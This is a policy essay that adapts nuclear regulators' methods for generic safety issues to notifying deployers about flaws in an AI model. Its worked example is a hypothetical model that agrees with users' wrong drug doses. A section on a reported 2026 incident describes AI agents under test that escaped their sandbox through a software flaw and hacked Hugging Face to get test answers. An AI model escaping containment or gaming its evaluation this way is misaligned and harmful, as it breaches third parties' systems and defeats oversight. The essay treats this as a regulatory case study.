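Once testers have traced Model M's dosing flaw to the weights, somebody has to decide how quickly to act. The NRC splits such decisions into three questions: whether the problem is an immediate safety concern, whether the affected plants may keep running while the staff work on it if it isn't, and whether a new requirement would do enough good to justify its cost. A plant may be safe enough to run for years with a weakness that is still worth repairing, and the NRC may have to order some repairs whatever they cost.

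### Permission to keep running

For reactors, the responsible office answers the first question using a procedure for risk-informed decisions about newly discovered problems. If it finds no immediate concern, it writes the justification for continued operation.

The NRC directive requires this document to show that plants can run "without having to implement any remedial actions" for as long as the agency needs to process the issue. Read literally, this requirement would exclude the steam-pipe problem of 1972, because the staff required extra inspections in the meantime.

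Whenever an issue moves forward, the staff also check whether the justification for letting the plants keep running still holds. The review panel's memoranda at the end of screening and of assessment should each include a justification. The memorandum that sends a rejected proposal to another NRC process should include one too, so that the question is still addressed when a problem leaves the program.

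The weakness of this arrangement is that an issue may spend ten years in the final stage without a scheduled review, because reviews depend on progress and have no fixed dates. A long delay is itself a good reason to look again. The lack of dates may be tolerable for a steam line, which changes slowly, but a hospital can start using a language model overnight, so an AI version of the arrangement would need an expiry date on each urgency judgment.

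### The formula the NRC used until 1999

From 1983 to 1999, the NRC ranked its issues by comparing the cost of a fix with the radiation exposure it would prevent. The NRC's *Appendix G*, part of its long-running compilation of generic issues, NUREG-0933, gives the formula:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| R | Cost of each unit of public exposure avoided | Dollars per person-rem |
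| C | Total cost of developing the fix and applying it at every affected plant | Dollars |
| N | Number of reactors affected | Reactors |
| F | Reduction in accident frequency that the fix would bring | Accidents per reactor per year |
| T | Average remaining life of the plants, assuming 40-year licenses | Years |
| D | Public radiation dose from one such accident | Person-rem |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a population's total dose is measured in person-rem. If 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem.

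In an invented case, a fix at 20 reactors, each with 20 years left, would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening at each reactor each year. The accident would expose the public to 1 million person-rem, the figure the NRC used for one of its categories of core melt. The fix would then avoid an expected 8,000 person-rem. If it cost $12 million in total, R would be $1,500 per person-rem.

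The staff combined R with the reduction in core damage frequency. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the nuclear fuel.

| Reduction in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | HIGH |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | MEDIUM | LOW |
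| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | LOW | DROP |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | DROP | DROP |

The invented case ranks HIGH. If the fix cost $20 million, R would be $2,500 and the rank would fall to MEDIUM. Cost made no difference at either end of the table, because the NRC considered some problems too serious to trade against money and others too small to pursue even if the fix was cheap. (The appendix also lists thresholds ten times lower, which probably date from before the NRC raised its limits in 1993.)

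The staff worked to resolve HIGH issues as early as practical, though a HIGH ranking generally didn't mean a prompt shutdown. They took up MEDIUM issues after the HIGH ones. They stopped pursuing LOW and DROP issues but periodically checked the LOW ones for new information.

The staff used crude inputs, assuming a uniform 340 people per square mile around each plant and no evacuation. They left a factor of 100 between HIGH and LOW partly because they knew their estimates could be far off, and when in serious doubt they generally chose the highest reasonable rank. They treated the result as an aid to judgment that other considerations could override.

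In June 1999, the screening process replaced the ranking. According to the NRC's introduction to the compilation, the agency then treated every issue that passed screening and received a number as highly significant. The 1999 procedure kept risk and cost thresholds as a guide for its screening panel. Neither document explains the change. A likely reason is that ranking helps when hundreds of issues compete for the same staff, as they did after Three Mile Island, and is less useful when only a few pass screening. A scheme that received thousands of AI flaw reports would be closer to the NRC's position in 1983 and would probably need a ranking.

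### When the NRC may order a change

Even a highly ranked issue did not automatically lead to a new requirement. Under *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the eCFR, the NRC can normally impose a backfit only if it finds that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase would justify the direct and indirect costs at the facility concerned. The regulation lists nine factors to consider, including the cost of downtime, any added complexity in running the plant, and whether the backfit is interim or final. Draft NRC guidance ties "substantial" partly to the reduction in core damage frequency, so that measure is used again at this stage.

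The NRC needs neither finding when it is bringing a plant back into line with existing rules or the plant's own written commitments, when the action is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or when it is defining what adequate protection means. The NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* still require a documented evaluation in these cases. If the danger requires immediate action, the agency may act first and write the evaluation afterward.

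A court decision supports the rule on adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the cost test that the NRC added in 1985. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, the court held that the NRC may not consider economic cost when it determines the standard of adequate protection. It may consider cost only for improvements beyond that level.

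The facility-by-facility test would give very different results for different deployers of Model M. Suppose a pharmacy chain on the pinned version would avoid nine injuries by switching early to the corrected model, and would spend $45,000 on retesting its product. Most people would accept that cost of $5,000 per injury avoided. A tutoring service might spend as much and avoid no injuries. The exception for written commitments may also have a counterpart in AI. If the developer has promised that its model will correct dangerous errors, it could hardly use cost as an excuse when the model fails to do so. But AI has no agreed equivalent of adequate protection, so nobody knows at what point cost should no longer be considered.

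The NRC is now considering a change to related rules for certified designs, which are standard reactor designs that the agency approves once and many companies can then use. The current rules permit a change to such a design if it contributes to "increased standardization", among other grounds. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule published in July 2026, would remove that ground and leave six others. It would also let the agency order a change at a single plant without weighing the loss of uniformity.

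The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order that called for "stringent thresholds" for design changes once construction is under way. The NRC also cites the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, where it found that considering standardization for each requested change was a burden with little benefit. It argues that plants will stay similar because a design change made on any of the other six grounds would still apply to every plant using the design. This argument is persuasive for the NRC's own changes. However, the proposal would also let licensees make more changes without the agency's approval, and plants that differ are harder to repair with one instruction. The NRC does not expect the differences to be large enough to cancel the benefits of a standard design.

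The agency's committee for reviewing generic requirements fully endorsed the change, according to *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee to Review Generic* (King, 2026). Public comment closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives February 26, 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under Executive Order 14300. The standardization proposal was therefore still pending then, and the existing ground remained in force.

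The closest AI equivalent would be forcing deployers off a pinned version only so that everyone runs the same one. The developer would have fewer versions to test and repair, but each deployer would have to retest its product. By the logic of the NRC's proposal, uniformity alone would not justify that expense, but a dangerous flaw in the old version could.

### Expected harm from Model M

The NRC's ranking formula multiplies how often something goes wrong by how bad it is and how long it can continue. The same approach works for a behavioral flaw, at least as a first estimate:

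Expected harms = triggering conversations per day × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × days exposed

Suppose users state a wrong dose to Model M in 40,000 conversations a day, and the model agrees with the wrong dose in 1 of every 2,000. That is 20 failures a day. If 5 percent of those failures lead to an injury, the flaw causes one expected injury a day, or roughly 270 to 550 over the 9 to 18 months that the NRC allows for screening alone.

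The inputs are all uncertain, so the next table varies one at a time and holds the others at their central values. The range for the failure rate is what a test of about 192,000 conversations would give, and the other two ranges are invented.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected injuries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering conversations per day | 40,000 | 20,000 to 80,000 | 0.5 to 2 |
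| Failure rate | 1 in 2,000 | 20 percent either way | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 5 percent | 0.5 to 20 percent | 0.1 to 4 |

The model injures someone about every 25 days if all three inputs are at their lowest, and nearly ten people a day if all three are at their highest. If the three errors are independent and the ranges are equally reliable, the chance of harm accounts for about 87 percent of the uncertainty in the injury rate (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale), the number of conversations for 12 percent, and the failure rate for 1 percent.

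This is awkward because developers can measure the failure rate more easily than any other input. After the first large test, running more conversations through the model would barely improve the estimate. Finding out what people did after the model agreed with them would be more useful. Following up 400 failures would give the chance of harm to within about two percentage points, but at 20 failures a day, collecting them would take 20 days, and about 20 people would be injured in that time. Using old conversation records would be quicker, where privacy rules allow it.

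The number of days exposed is different because it is partly a choice, made by whoever controls the update.

The total also does not show the risk to each deployer. Spread evenly over 3,000 deployers, one injury a day is one injury per deployer about every eight years. A deployer considering only its own product could reasonably conclude that the flaw was negligible. The NRC had a similar difficulty with fleets of reactors, and when an issue affected more than 30 plants, its staff also considered the total effect on all of them. An AI assessment would need both the total and a figure for each deployer, since the risk will not be spread evenly. If the pharmacy chain handles 4,000 of the 40,000 conversations, it can expect an injury every ten days.

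### Where reactor methods fit badly

Reactor analysts have better material to work with. To estimate an accident's frequency, NRC staff identified the specific events that could cause it and, if possible, traced how failures could combine. They preferred operating data, usually from the event reports that licensees file. To estimate the consequences, they had a table that listed standard releases and an estimated public dose for each. Some numbers still came from engineering judgment, and the analyst had to state the basis for that judgment.

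The failure rate for a behavioral flaw has to come from testing the whole model on inputs that resemble real use, because there is no comparable parts list showing how often a particular group of weights fails. Those inputs can go out of date even when the model stays the same. If a new deployer brings in thousands of anxious patients, both the number of triggering conversations and the way people phrase them will change.

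Deliberate exploitation is a more serious problem for the formula. A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 describes people who come across the flaw by accident. Someone who finds a wording that works half the time raises the rate a thousandfold for themselves and for anyone they share it with. This matters little for the dosing flaw, since few people would try to get wrong advice about their medicine. For a flaw that lets users obtain instructions for a weapon, an average over ordinary conversations would be almost meaningless. The NRC largely separates deliberate harm from accidents. Under the directive, proposals about physical security typically leave the generic issues program, although the security office may choose to keep them in. An AI scheme could do the same and judge exploitable flaws by what a determined person can achieve.

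Diffuse harm is another common objection. Sycophancy, for example, might make millions of people slightly more confident in bad decisions without injuring anyone identifiable. Nuclear regulators addressed a similar problem with the person-rem, which adds up small radiation doses across a large population. They could do this because they had a common unit for the harm. Slightly worse judgment has no accepted unit, and would be hard to add to a harm such as an overdose.

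Risk scores are also hard to add together because issues overlap. The NRC assessed each issue separately and recognized that the sum could exceed the plants' total risk, since one accident might be counted under several issues. It estimated that the human-factors issues together might overstate the human contribution to risk by up to a factor of two. AI flaws would overlap at least as much. For example, "agrees with wrong doses" and "gives in when users insist" apply to many of the same conversations, so a panel that added their scores would count some injuries twice.

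The best reply to these objections is that the NRC does not require numbers and accepts qualitative factors. Its 1999 procedure relied more on expert judgment for nuclear materials issues than for reactor issues. Under the old ranking method, staff also had to consider expert controversy and poorly defined problems. So the lack of a good estimate is no reason to leave a flaw unassessed. But qualitative judgment works best among people who broadly agree on what they are trying to prevent. Reactor specialists have shared core damage as a reference point for decades, while a panel on AI flaws might include a doctor, a security researcher and a teacher with no such reference point in common.

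### Severity scales and whether raters agree

AI has no severity scale as well established as core damage frequency is for reactors. The FLARE-AI form's opening questions about actual harm and malicious use can roughly sort flaws, but they cannot rank two flaws that have both caused harm. Its designers tested the form's usability, which doesn't show whether two people would judge the same flaw equally severe.

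Two raters could easily disagree about how urgent Model M's flaw is, even if they read the same test results and make no arithmetic mistakes. Suppose a scale rates a flaw HIGH at one or more expected injuries a day and MEDIUM at 0.1 to 1. A rater who thinks 1 percent of failures cause harm would expect 0.2 injuries a day and choose MEDIUM, while one who thinks 20 percent do would expect four and choose HIGH.

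If the two raters reported only their labels, nobody would know why the labels differed. Reporting their inputs too would show that they disagree about what patients do, which somebody could investigate. Before anyone uses a scale to make important decisions, its designers should also have several people independently rate the same set of past flaws. Wide bands, like the NRC's factor of 100 between HIGH and LOW, would reduce disagreement, but they would also give quite different flaws the same rating.

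### Justifying the continued use of a flawed model

At one expected injury a day, the dosing flaw would probably count as an immediate concern, and somebody would have to act before any panel met. They could act without switching the model off, but leaving it on would require a written justification. No AI developer is known to write such a document in the NRC's sense. The contents below are inferred from the NRC's requirements and from how a model differs from a plant.

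| Part | What it would contain for Model M |
|---|---|
| Scope | The test that defines the flaw, and the versions and access routes covered |
| Expected harm | One injury a day in total, with the range, plus a figure for the most exposed deployers |
| Harm of withdrawal | What users would do without the model, and how many would be injured |
| Conditions | Any interim measure that the justification depends on |
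| Expiry | A date, and events that require an earlier review |

The harm of withdrawal deserves more attention than it gets in the nuclear procedure. When a reactor shuts down, other power stations usually replace its electricity, and the NRC's ranking method counted the loss as money, at $300,000 a day. Switching off Model M could injure the people the shutdown was meant to protect, because the model corrects the wrong dose in 1,999 of every 2,000 conversations, or 39,980 times a day.

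The value of these corrections depends on how many of the errors other sources would catch. If 5 percent of uncorrected errors lead to injury, as in the original calculation, withdrawal would cause more than one injury a day unless pharmacists, labels and other sources caught at least 99.95 percent of the errors. The 5 percent figure may be too high, since a person who gets no answer is probably more cautious than one whose mistake the model has endorsed. But even if only 1 percent led to injury, other sources would still have to catch at least 99.75 percent of the errors.

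These figures suggest that a complete shutdown would be a bad idea. But any widely useful model could pass the same test with quite a serious flaw. Comparing only continued use with a shutdown also leaves out better options. A deployer might display the official dose range beside every answer about a drug, which would preserve the corrections and catch some of the errors. The justification should compare continued use with the safest practical alternative and give the reasons for rejecting any safer option. In keeping with the court's ruling on adequate protection, it could count injuries caused by withdrawal but should leave out the developer's lost revenue.

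The AI document would have to depart from the NRC's wording here, because the NRC's justification assumes that plants need no remedial action while they wait. Deployers can often add a filter or restrict a use within a day, so a justification that assumed they would do nothing would be hard to defend. The conclusion could also differ between deployers. The tutoring service could carry on as before, while the pharmacy chain might have to add the dose display or stop using the model for questions about medicines.

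The expiry date matters because a lack of complaints would prove very little. If one person were injured per day on average and only 1 injury in 50 were reported to the developer, the developer would have an 87 percent chance of receiving no reports in a given week. A justification for Model M might therefore expire after two weeks, or sooner if the number of wrong-dose conversations doubled or someone found a wording that reliably triggered the flaw.

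## Who could issue a notice and what it could require

Keeping Model M in use under conditions, such as showing the official dose range beside each answer, works only if someone tells 3,000 deployers about the conditions and can require them to comply. In nuclear regulation, one agency, the NRC, does both. It can address many plants at once in several ways, which differ in urgency and in how a plant must respond.

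| Instrument | What the NRC asks of a plant | What the plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | To consider whether another plant's experience applies to it | Nothing; it need not reply |
| Generic letter | Information, action or both, on a technical matter that is not urgent | Usually reply |
| Bulletin | Information, and sometimes action, on an urgent matter | Reply in writing |
| Order | A specific change to how it operates or what its license allows | Comply, though it can ask for a hearing |

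NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, an older guide, describes the first three. The staff publish a draft generic letter for public comment, but they can send an urgent bulletin without doing so. Under the guide, the staff normally require an answer to a generic letter only if they cannot get the information another way, whereas NRC's *Generic Communications Program*, a web page from 2017, describes these letters as typically requiring one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10*, plant employees check whether a notice applies to their site and, where appropriate, add it to training and procedures.

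Only an order obliges a plant to change anything. A bulletin can request a change, but the plant's legal duty is to answer.

### Written answers and defect reports

Under section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations, a licensee must, on request, submit written statements under oath to help the Commission decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke its license. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* explains that the staff can use this power when they find a potential problem at one or more plants and need to judge whether it is serious enough for an order. A licensee that declines a requested change therefore has to explain why, under oath, to the agency that could order it.

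The agency has to justify the burden of each request by the possible importance of the problem, unless it is only checking that a plant complies with its existing license terms. eCFR's *Information requests* gives it nearly the same power under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and cooling in an extreme event, and used 50.54(f) letters to demand new analyses of their earthquake and flood risks.

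The NRC also relies on suppliers to report defects. Part 21 of its regulations covers suppliers of basic components, which are parts or services whose failure could create a substantial safety hazard. Under the rule as of July 2026, given in eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a supplier that discovers a deviation has 60 days to either determine whether it is a reportable defect or file an interim report stating when it will know. It must inform a responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation. That officer then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. A supplier that used all the time allowed, without filing an interim report, would first notify the NRC about 69 days after discovering the deviation.

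The written report includes the number and location of the defective components, as far as the supplier knows. Model M's developer could provide this information for its 2,000 direct customers, but probably not for the other 1,000 deployers.

Part 21 does not generally require suppliers to warn their customers directly. However, a supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation itself must tell the purchasers within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so that they can evaluate it. AI developers would probably be in this position most of the time, since deployers are better placed to find out what users do after a wrong answer.

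### What the nuclear industry does for itself

American nuclear operators also monitor each other. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include employees of other plants visit each site about every two years and grade it. INPO circulates reports of events that could happen at other plants. For the most serious events, it recommends specific actions, and teams check on later visits whether members took them.

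INPO cannot fine or close a plant. Its influence comes largely from chief executives seeing how their plants' grades compare and knowing that another accident anywhere could shut down all their plants. Insurers also take the grades into account. INPO does not publish the grades, which probably makes members more frank but keeps outsiders from judging how well the system works.

Owners' groups do more technical work. Companies with reactors of similar design pay jointly for engineering studies, so the NRC can review one analysis instead of dozens. The generic issues directive allows for this, since NRC research managers are responsible under it for involving industry in finding solutions where appropriate. If the industry fixes a problem voluntarily, the NRC can endorse the fix in a regulatory issue summary, which imposes no requirement.

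Deployers of one AI model could save a lot of work in the same way. If the 700 deployers that use Model M through cloud hosts each ran the 6,000-conversation test, they would need 4.2 million conversations. If there were three hosts and the deployers shared one test per host, they would need only 18,000. Every deployer would still have to check its own prompt and filters. AI developers have their own industry body, but the deployers of a particular model have no well-known equivalent.

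### Possible issuers of an AI notice

An issuer of AI notices would need to hear about flaws, know whom to warn and be able to require a correction. It should also have no reason to downplay flaws. The NRC largely meets these conditions for reactors, but no candidate for issuing AI notices meets all of them.

| Candidate | Hears of flaws | Knows the deployers | Can compel a correction | Independent of the developer |
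|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, often first | Its direct customers | On its own servers | No |
| Cloud host | Some, from customers and developers | Its own customers | On its own service | Partly |
| CERT Coordination Center | When someone reports one | No | No, but it can publish | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | From its members | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Mainly serious incidents | No | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes |
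| US state authorities | A narrow class of incidents | No | Only through the courts | Yes |
| US and UK government AI institutes | By testing models | No | No | Yes, but they often need the developer's consent for access |

The developer is best placed to send a notice quickly, but it also has the most to lose, since a notice may help competitors and give injured users evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic's public accounts of its 2025 and 2026 faults show that a developer will sometimes publish embarrassing details, but users had already complained about those faults. A developer must be more willing to disclose problems if it is to warn deployers of a flaw that nobody outside the company has noticed.

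A cloud host can warn customers the developer doesn't know about and stop offering a flawed version. But it earns money whenever customers use the model, and some of the largest hosts have invested heavily in the developers whose models they sell.

The CERT Coordination Center has no legal power over software companies, but its standard policy is to publish a security weakness 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The prospect of publication gives companies a reason to hurry, and the delay gives them time to fix the weakness before attackers learn of it. Model M's dosing flaw involves no attacker, so the center could publish it immediately, and deployers could start displaying the official doses that day.

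The Frontier Model Forum resembles INPO only superficially, because its members are mostly in the position of reactor vendors, while INPO's members operate the plants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum doesn't inspect deployments or have a list of them. It would be more useful for a flaw that several developers' models share, because the members could compare results before anyone knew which customers to warn.

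The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models, largely by agreement with developers. They may find a dangerous flaw before any deployer does, but their agreements do not let them order a correction. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends outside evaluators that can examine a model without the developer's cooperation and take no money from the organizations they evaluate. Government institutes take no such money, but they generally need the developer's cooperation to examine a model.

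### AI incident laws in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have written reporting rules for developers of the most capable models. Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. None of these rules requires developers to alert deployers to a newly discovered flaw.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
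|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Covers a flaw that has not yet caused harm? | Not the incident reports, but the Commission can act on a risk | Only if the model deceives its developer in certain ways | Same definition as California |
| Requires the developer to tell deployers? | Only through general documentation | No | No |
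| Who can order a correction or withdrawal? | The European Commission | No agency | No agency |
| Status | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly led to harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes them as 2 to 15 days for the first report, updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and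 a final report within 60 days after that. The first report is due within 10 days for a death and within 15 days for serious harm to health.

Signatories must also give deployers, users and others a clear way to report incidents to them. Information therefore has to go from deployers to the developer and from the developer to the AI Office, but the Code sets no deadline for warning deployers. The Act does require developers to give companies that build on their models up-to-date technical documentation that covers the models' limitations. A developer could add Model M's dosing flaw to that documentation, but a hospital that read it before launching its product might never see the update.

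The Commission's powers are the closest AI counterpart to the NRC's. It can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer mitigate it. Where necessary, it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, a developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act before anyone is injured, but it would have to show a risk of systemic scale, and a flaw that hurts one person a day might not qualify.

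California's law has a much narrower purpose. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

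Model M could injure 365 people in a year without its developer having to report anything in California. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries, but only if they all arise from a single incident, and the dosing flaw injures people one at a time. The other categories of reportable incident that require harm involve stolen or altered weights and loss of control over a model.

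According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The penalties are for breaking the law's own requirements, such as its incident-reporting rule. A developer that promptly reports an incident and then does nothing about it would not break that rule. New York will have a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services and a much shorter reporting deadline, but neither state gives any agency the power to withdraw a model.

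The AI deadlines are shorter than Part 21's 69 days, but the nuclear period starts earlier. It begins when a supplier discovers a deviation that *could* create a serious hazard if left uncorrected. Most of the AI deadlines start only after someone has been harmed. For a flaw like Model M's, a 60-day evaluation that begins on discovery would be far more useful than a 72-hour report that the flaw would never trigger.

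California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, four months after an incident that the existing law had missed, the Governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They found a previously unknown weakness in a program called Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers.

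Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, reported it to law enforcement, and told the public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not yet know which model was responsible, so it could not have warned the model's other users.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Reuters, as relayed by Paganini (2026), found that the agents had operated for more than a week before OpenAI noticed, and that by then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI also says that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two companies' teams made contact, which is consistent with at least part of the Reuters report.

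OpenAI told the maker of Artifactory about the weakness and said it would continue to notify the owners of other services where its models had used exposed passwords or keys. It also shut down the unreleased model and restricted access to it. In its account, OpenAI does not mention notifying deployers of GPT-5.6 Sol. They may not have needed notice, because the test had removed protections that OpenAI uses in its products. But a bank using the model would reasonably have wanted to know whether its own agents might break out of their restrictions to finish a task, and California's incident law gave it no right to an answer.

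OpenAI also chose the outside investigators, which were the security company CrowdStrike and the AI research organizations METR and Redwood Research. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two research organizations published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside analysis was detailed but covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded, terms that a plant operator cannot set when it receives a 50.54(f) letter.

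State officials had little to add. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had found the question less clear. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially greater risk of catastrophe, because the damage was limited. They argue that requiring such conditions to be met before a report is due gets the order backward, because officials often need the report to find out whether an incident meets them. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

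California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the first public authority to seek a binding correction. He opened an investigation after the attack and sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. The suit was brought under the state's public nuisance law, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from practices he considers risky. At least eight states were already suing the company over ChatGPT's behavior, including dangerous medical advice. General law can therefore apply to flaws that the AI statutes don't cover, but a judge has to decide each case, and many people may use the model in the meantime.

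OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The complaint may be fair, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But if OpenAI is right, the problem resembles a generic issue in the NRC's sense, and a judgment against one company would not fix the problem at the others. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

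### One central issuer

The break-in is a good reason to have a central public body issue notices. It could ask every developer whether its agents behave similarly, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had the authority to do. It could also compare reports from many deployers, and it would have less reason than a developer to describe a flaw as minor. Deployers could look for warnings in one place instead of following dozens of company blogs.

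Several existing proposals contain parts of this. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate and, where appropriate, to share information with the public and vulnerable companies. They warn that reports are of little use if kept inside a state agency with limited authority. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes further by proposing that developers write a structured argument, before releasing a model, that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

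Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the model, and require *all* relevant developers to improve their safety procedures. Of the powers in these proposals, that last one is the closest to how the NRC treats shared problems. But the proposal covers only extreme threats from publicly released systems. It would not cover Model M's dosing flaw or, as written, probably the break-in, which happened during an internal test. It also focuses on what developers report to the government and has no procedure for notifying deployers.

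Capture by industry is a serious risk for any central issuer. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and how FAA managers overruled their own engineers. An AI regulator might depend on developers even more, because people learn to evaluate the most advanced models mainly by building them. Barkett and colleagues propose a separate investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Their argument supports separating investigation from regulation, but not leaving developers to issue the notices.

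A central issuer can also gain more power than the law gives it. In 1998, a US Senate committee complained that the NRC often imposed requirements informally, including through generic communications "that reactor operators feel obligated to follow" (quoted in an NRC staff paper, 1999). AI deployers would be at least as likely to treat a request as an order, because many are small companies with no regulatory staff. The NRC's backfit rule requires the agency to consider cost before imposing most new requirements, but an informal request that everyone obeys can escape that check unless the agency applies the rule to requests too.

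The NRC's record also gives little reason to expect an AI agency to act quickly. NRC staff were often late with even the first check, and an AI agency would probably receive many more reports. Companies that operate across borders would be another problem for a national agency. If the European Commission made a developer withdraw a pinned version and the United States did not, an international company might have to run different models in different offices and test both.

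The objection about sector regulators is harder to answer. A general AI agency could establish that Model M agrees with wrong doses, but a medicines regulator would know that the error is much more dangerous for a blood thinner than for an antacid, and whether a pharmacist normally checks the dose before the patient takes the drug. A notice that gave every deployer the same instructions would probably be too strict for the tutoring service and too weak for the pharmacy chain.

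### Developer notice with public powers behind it

These objections are much weaker if the developer sends the notice and a public body intervenes only when the developer stays silent or does too little. The developer knows the model and most of the recipients. The public body would need the power to demand answers and order a correction, but it would not have to process every flaw itself.

Model M gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the flaw causes one injury a day until deployers receive a notice, and that all of them then act at once. A willing developer sends the notice after two days. A public body takes 60 days, whether or not the developer cooperates. If nobody sends a notice, the flaw lasts a year. With *p* as the chance that the developer stays silent, the expected number of injuries is:

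| Arrangement | Formula | If *p* is 10 percent | If *p* is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 2(1 − *p*) + 365*p* | 38 | 111 |
| Public body alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Developer first, public body behind it | 2(1 − *p*) + 60*p* | 8 | 19 |

With these invented figures, relying on the developer alone is better than relying on the public body alone if the developer stays silent in fewer than about 16 percent of cases. Combining them is better than relying on either alone for any *p* between zero and one.

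The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the combined arrangement. The first is that the public body can learn about the flaw without the developer's help. If its only source is a developer that is hiding the flaw, the combined arrangement does no better than the developer alone. A reporting duty like Part 21's would reduce this problem, and so would a way for outsiders to report flaws, such as the FLARE-AI system. The second assumption is that public powers don't make developers more hesitant. If fear of an order led lawyers to delay each notice by 30 days, the combined arrangement would produce about 33 injuries at a *p* of 10 percent, only slightly fewer than the 38 for an unsupervised developer. Arnold and Llerena note a similar problem with voluntary disclosure, which brings more scrutiny to companies that cooperate than to those that keep quiet. One remedy would be to penalize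 concealing a flaw much more heavily than having one.

The European Commission already has most of the powers the public body would need, at least for systemic risks, but Europe does not yet require developers to alert deployers within a fixed time. The United States does not require this either, and it has no agency with general authority to order a correction.

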